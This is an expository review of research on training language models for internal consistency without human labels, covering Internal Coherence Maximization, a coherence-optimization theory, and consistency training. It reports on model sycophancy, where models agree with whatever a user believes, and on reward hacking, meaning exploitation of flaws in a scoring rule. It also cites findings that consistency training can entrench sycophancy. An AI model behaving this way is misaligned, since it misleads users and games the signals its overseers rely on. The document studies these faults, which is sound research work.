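Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to rule out such features with a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims as true or false and then trains the model on the labels. A claim might be that a solution to a math problem is correct, or that one response is more helpful than another. The labels should not contradict each other, and each should also be easy to predict from the others.

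To measure this mutual predictability, ICM shows a pretrained model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability it gives to the label of the remaining claim. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms. The score of a set of labels is

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − contradictions

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and α is a weight. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

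1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. Four of the 16 possible sets of labels meet this condition. The table shows three of them and one set that doesn't.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Contradictory pairs | Mutual predictability |
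|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0 | High: the labels follow the usual meaning of "harmless" |
| True, false, true, false | 0 | Lower: the labels follow one rule, but the opposite of the usual meaning |
| False, true, true, false | 0 | Low: neither pair helps to predict the other |
| All true | 2 | High: every label is the same |

Contrast-consistent search cannot distinguish the first row from the second, but ICM can, because the pretrained model has learned what "harmless" means from human text. Although ICM uses no labels for the task, it depends heavily on this pretraining.

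The score alone doesn't reliably exclude the last row. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction costs 2 points. Lowering the probability of a single label from 95% to 90% costs 2.7. This may be why they found many contradictions when they only maximized the score. Their search therefore also repairs contradictions directly:

1. Give random labels to a few randomly chosen claims (usually eight) and repair any contradictions.
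2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims with a logical connection to labelled ones get about 100 times the usual weight.
3. Give it the label with the highest probability, given all the other labelled claims.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).

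The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 10, but less than a 1% chance when T is 1. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels even if the first steps lower U. The search needed an average of two to four steps per claim.

### How accurate the labels were

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on gold or human labels. The mathematics claims came from GSM8K, and the truthfulness claims came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The Alpaca task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and the last task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy in percent.

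| Task | ICM | Gold or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Truthfulness | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Helpfulness | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | Not tested |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks. On helpfulness it beat human labels, probably because each training label came from one person while the test used the majority of four people's judgements. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues thought the results seemed too good, so they repeated the experiment after deleting the labels from the file, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model.

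They also randomly changed gold labels until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels as examples did substantially worse than models given ICM's. Errors that follow a pattern did less harm here than random ones, whereas Wilson and colleagues found the opposite when they corrupted rewards by response length. ICM's errors may have done less harm because ICM tends to mislabel claims that the model would get wrong even after training on gold labels.

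Even when the search started with every label wrong, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. Without the ban on contradictions, the search still usually worked on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always gave every claim the same label.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels that always marked the sun poem as better would contain no contradictions and would be easy to predict for anyone who noticed the rule. But the pretrained model doesn't associate the sun with good poetry, so nothing steered the search toward those labels. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can bring out only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning those it already connects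 with the task description.

### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest test used Claude 4 Sonnet. Production examples are too long to fit together in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues instead divided the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one, used it to relabel the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way, by which response was more helpful, harmless and honest.

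Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants' responses to the prompts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The average scores were about equal. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality for mathematics and code.

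These scores come from another reward model, so they don't directly measure whether the responses were right. RewardBench includes the preferred response for each prompt, which allows a more direct comparison of the two reward models. The one trained on ICM's labels was 79% accurate on average, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better. The difference was clearest on two difficult sets, one of chat and one of mathematics, where the model trained on human labels reached 66% and most of the others were close to chance.

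### Why coherent answers might be accurate

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a pretrained model:

χ = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each answer depends on the ones before it, whereas in ICM it depends on all the others. The negative of χ is the number of bits needed to describe the whole set, so a coherent set has a short description. To find such sets, their algorithm repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. When two copies of a model debate by repeatedly revising their arguments in response to each other, they follow the same procedure with only two questions.

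One of their examples is about which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%. Four other combinations have 17.5% each: mustard or some other sauce on the burger, with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers and the most likely to be right on both questions. On each question alone, however, mayonnaise is right 30% of the time, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each right 35% of the time. Maximizing coherence can therefore lower average accuracy even when all the probabilities are correct.

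The theory's guarantees require some gold labels. Suppose there are N questions with gold labels, chosen at random. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on those questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 gold labels and δ at 5%, the limit is 11 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 10 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. Coherence therefore makes a good result on the labelled questions more trustworthy. As the number of gold labels, N, approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, so it guarantees nothing.

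A second theorem concerns the choice of probability model. Among methods that penalize long descriptions, the best guarantee comes from the probability model closest to the distribution that generates the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The order in which the model reads the answers must not affect their joint probability. This is only approximately true of language models.
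- The guarantee covers very unlucky outcomes, where δ is extremely small. It is a lower limit on accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues stress that having the best lower limit doesn't make a method the best in practice.
- What the pretrained model considers probable must be close to what is correct.

ICM uses no gold labels, so the third assumption matters most there. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone can be equivalent to maximizing coherence and gold-label accuracy together, because the pretrained model has already absorbed the information in its training data. They give a heuristic argument but no proof.

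In small experiments, Qiu and colleagues applied the algorithm to sets of 100 GSM8K questions, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with fixed parameters. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires gold labels. The model's developer reports 44.4% on GSM8K, so most of the gain could come from prompting that brings out abilities the model already has. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half of the new answers without reference to the latest ones.

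Another experiment tested coherence as a sign of honesty. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to applied mathematics problems and, when told to, convincing but incorrect ones. Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But when Qiu and colleagues grouped about five related problems and measured how much more probable the solutions were together than separately, the honest ones scored higher. False solutions to related problems evidently fitted together less well than true ones. However, a model trained for coherence would optimize its false solutions to fit together, which GPT-5 had not done.

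### A general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency between inputs much more widely. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They propose adding a function φ that scores a group of inputs and outputs together. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not, and training maximizes its average:

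average of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

A consistency rule specifies how a model's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a certain way. For example, the model must give equivalent answers to a question and its paraphrase, and if two statements contradict each other, it must not accept both.

Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user believes. One user asks whether MSG, a flavour enhancer, is harmful, and the model says yes. Another asks whether it is safe, and the model says yes again. A rater who sees only one conversation might approve of the answer. The two answers contradict each other, so φ is −1. The model could raise φ to 0 by telling both users that MSG is safe, but also by telling both that it is harmful.

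Pres and colleagues give another example with the same problem. They imagine a model that has learned "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" and should now reject everything that contradicts it. The statement is false, since four emperors have followed Meiji, but a model that accepted it and denied that Japan has an emperor today would still satisfy the rule.

To guard against useless or wrong solutions, Pres and colleagues would combine consistency training with an ordinary training objective. They would maximize L + λ · (average of φ), where L is the ordinary objective, based on correct data or external rewards, and λ sets the weight of consistency. They discuss this combination mainly as protection against trivial solutions, such as a model that avoids contradictions by being overly cautious. It also protects against consistent errors, but only where the correct data contradict them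 directly or through a chain of related questions. If all the data on MSG are missing, L does not distinguish between the two consistent pairs of answers.

### Consistency training against sycophancy

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, avoided part of this problem by training in one direction only. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer and fine-tuned the model to give the recorded answer. Because the recorded answer was fixed, training could not achieve consistency by making it sycophantic too. A second method trained the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to match on the two prompts.

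They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from three datasets and tested them on MMLU. Both methods were about equally effective at making the models less likely to choose a wrong answer that a user had suggested. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion did not suffer, and with the first method it rose by about two standard errors in the two 27-billion-parameter models. Because the study compares several models and methods, this is only weak evidence of improvement, but it is good evidence that the training did no general harm. Fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results overall.

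The training could hardly have improved accuracy much, because its targets were the model's own answers to questions that didn't include a user's opinion. If a model answers that MSG is harmful when nobody offers an opinion, the training teaches it to give the same answer to a user who says MSG is safe. Irpan and colleagues say the method strengthens good behaviour a model already has and doesn't teach new behaviour. The test also used only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't measure whether the models became less likely to accept correct ones.

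Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, got a different result. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both of Irpan and colleagues' methods. Most of the others compare responses to a single prompt, for example by choosing the most confident of three. The training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule) and a broad tendency towards harmful advice. But with every method, sycophancy increased more often than it decreased. It decreased in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These figures don't show how large the changes were.

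The origin of the fault may explain part of the disagreement. Africa and Mani made models sycophantic by training them on mathematics problems where the user always gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear only some of the time and strengthens stable ones.

Africa and Mani prove that selecting the highest-scoring of several responses makes a fault more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half of the time, and its agreeing responses always have higher confidence. Choosing the most confident of three responses then yields agreement 87.5% of the time. If the agreeing responses always had lower confidence, the figure would be 12.5%. But they report that selection explains only some of the changes.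 Fine-tuning on a model's own outputs, even without selection, accounts for much of the reduction in the less stable faults.

### Whether a coherent story is likely to be true

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about beliefs. In 1907, Bertrand Russell objected to defining truth as coherence because a false statement can be part of a coherent story. His example was the false statement that Bishop Stubbs, who died a natural death, was hanged for murder. One can invent other details that fit the hanging, and checking the story only against itself would not show that it is false.

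Qiu and colleagues reply that coherence optimization starts from what a pretrained model has already learned. A conspiracy theory may be internally consistent, but it conflicts with most of the model's training data, so its joint probability is low. They admit that it is an open question whether this is enough to single out the truth. They also point out that people often recognized false ideologies when these clashed with new observations or ideas. In those cases the correction came from information outside the original set of beliefs, which a model doesn't get when it trains only on its own answers.

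ICM's 91% on TruthfulQA supports the reply, because the questions target popular misconceptions and the method still mostly found the right answers. But writers have often corrected many of these misconceptions. If most text on a subject repeats a mistake and little corrects it, the false answers may be both consistent with each other and the most probable.

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses' accounts. If several people independently give accounts that fit together, the accounts are probably true even if no single witness is very reliable. Answers from one model are more like several statements from a single witness. Their consistency is good evidence that they are correct only if a mistake in one answer would probably have led to a contradiction with another.

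Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answers to a group of related questions are all correct in 60% of cases, and that a group containing a mistake still has a 20% chance of being consistent. The probability that a consistent group is entirely correct is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%. If every mistake came from a misconception that affected all the related answers equally, groups with mistakes would always be consistent, and the probability would stay at 60%.

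Before training, 32% of the groups contained a contradiction. Suppose training removes all of these contradictions. If it always corrected the mistaken answers, 92% of groups would be correct. If it always changed the other answers to agree with the mistake, 60% would be correct. The model would earn the full reward in both cases, and checking its answers for consistency would no longer help anyone find the remaining mistakes.
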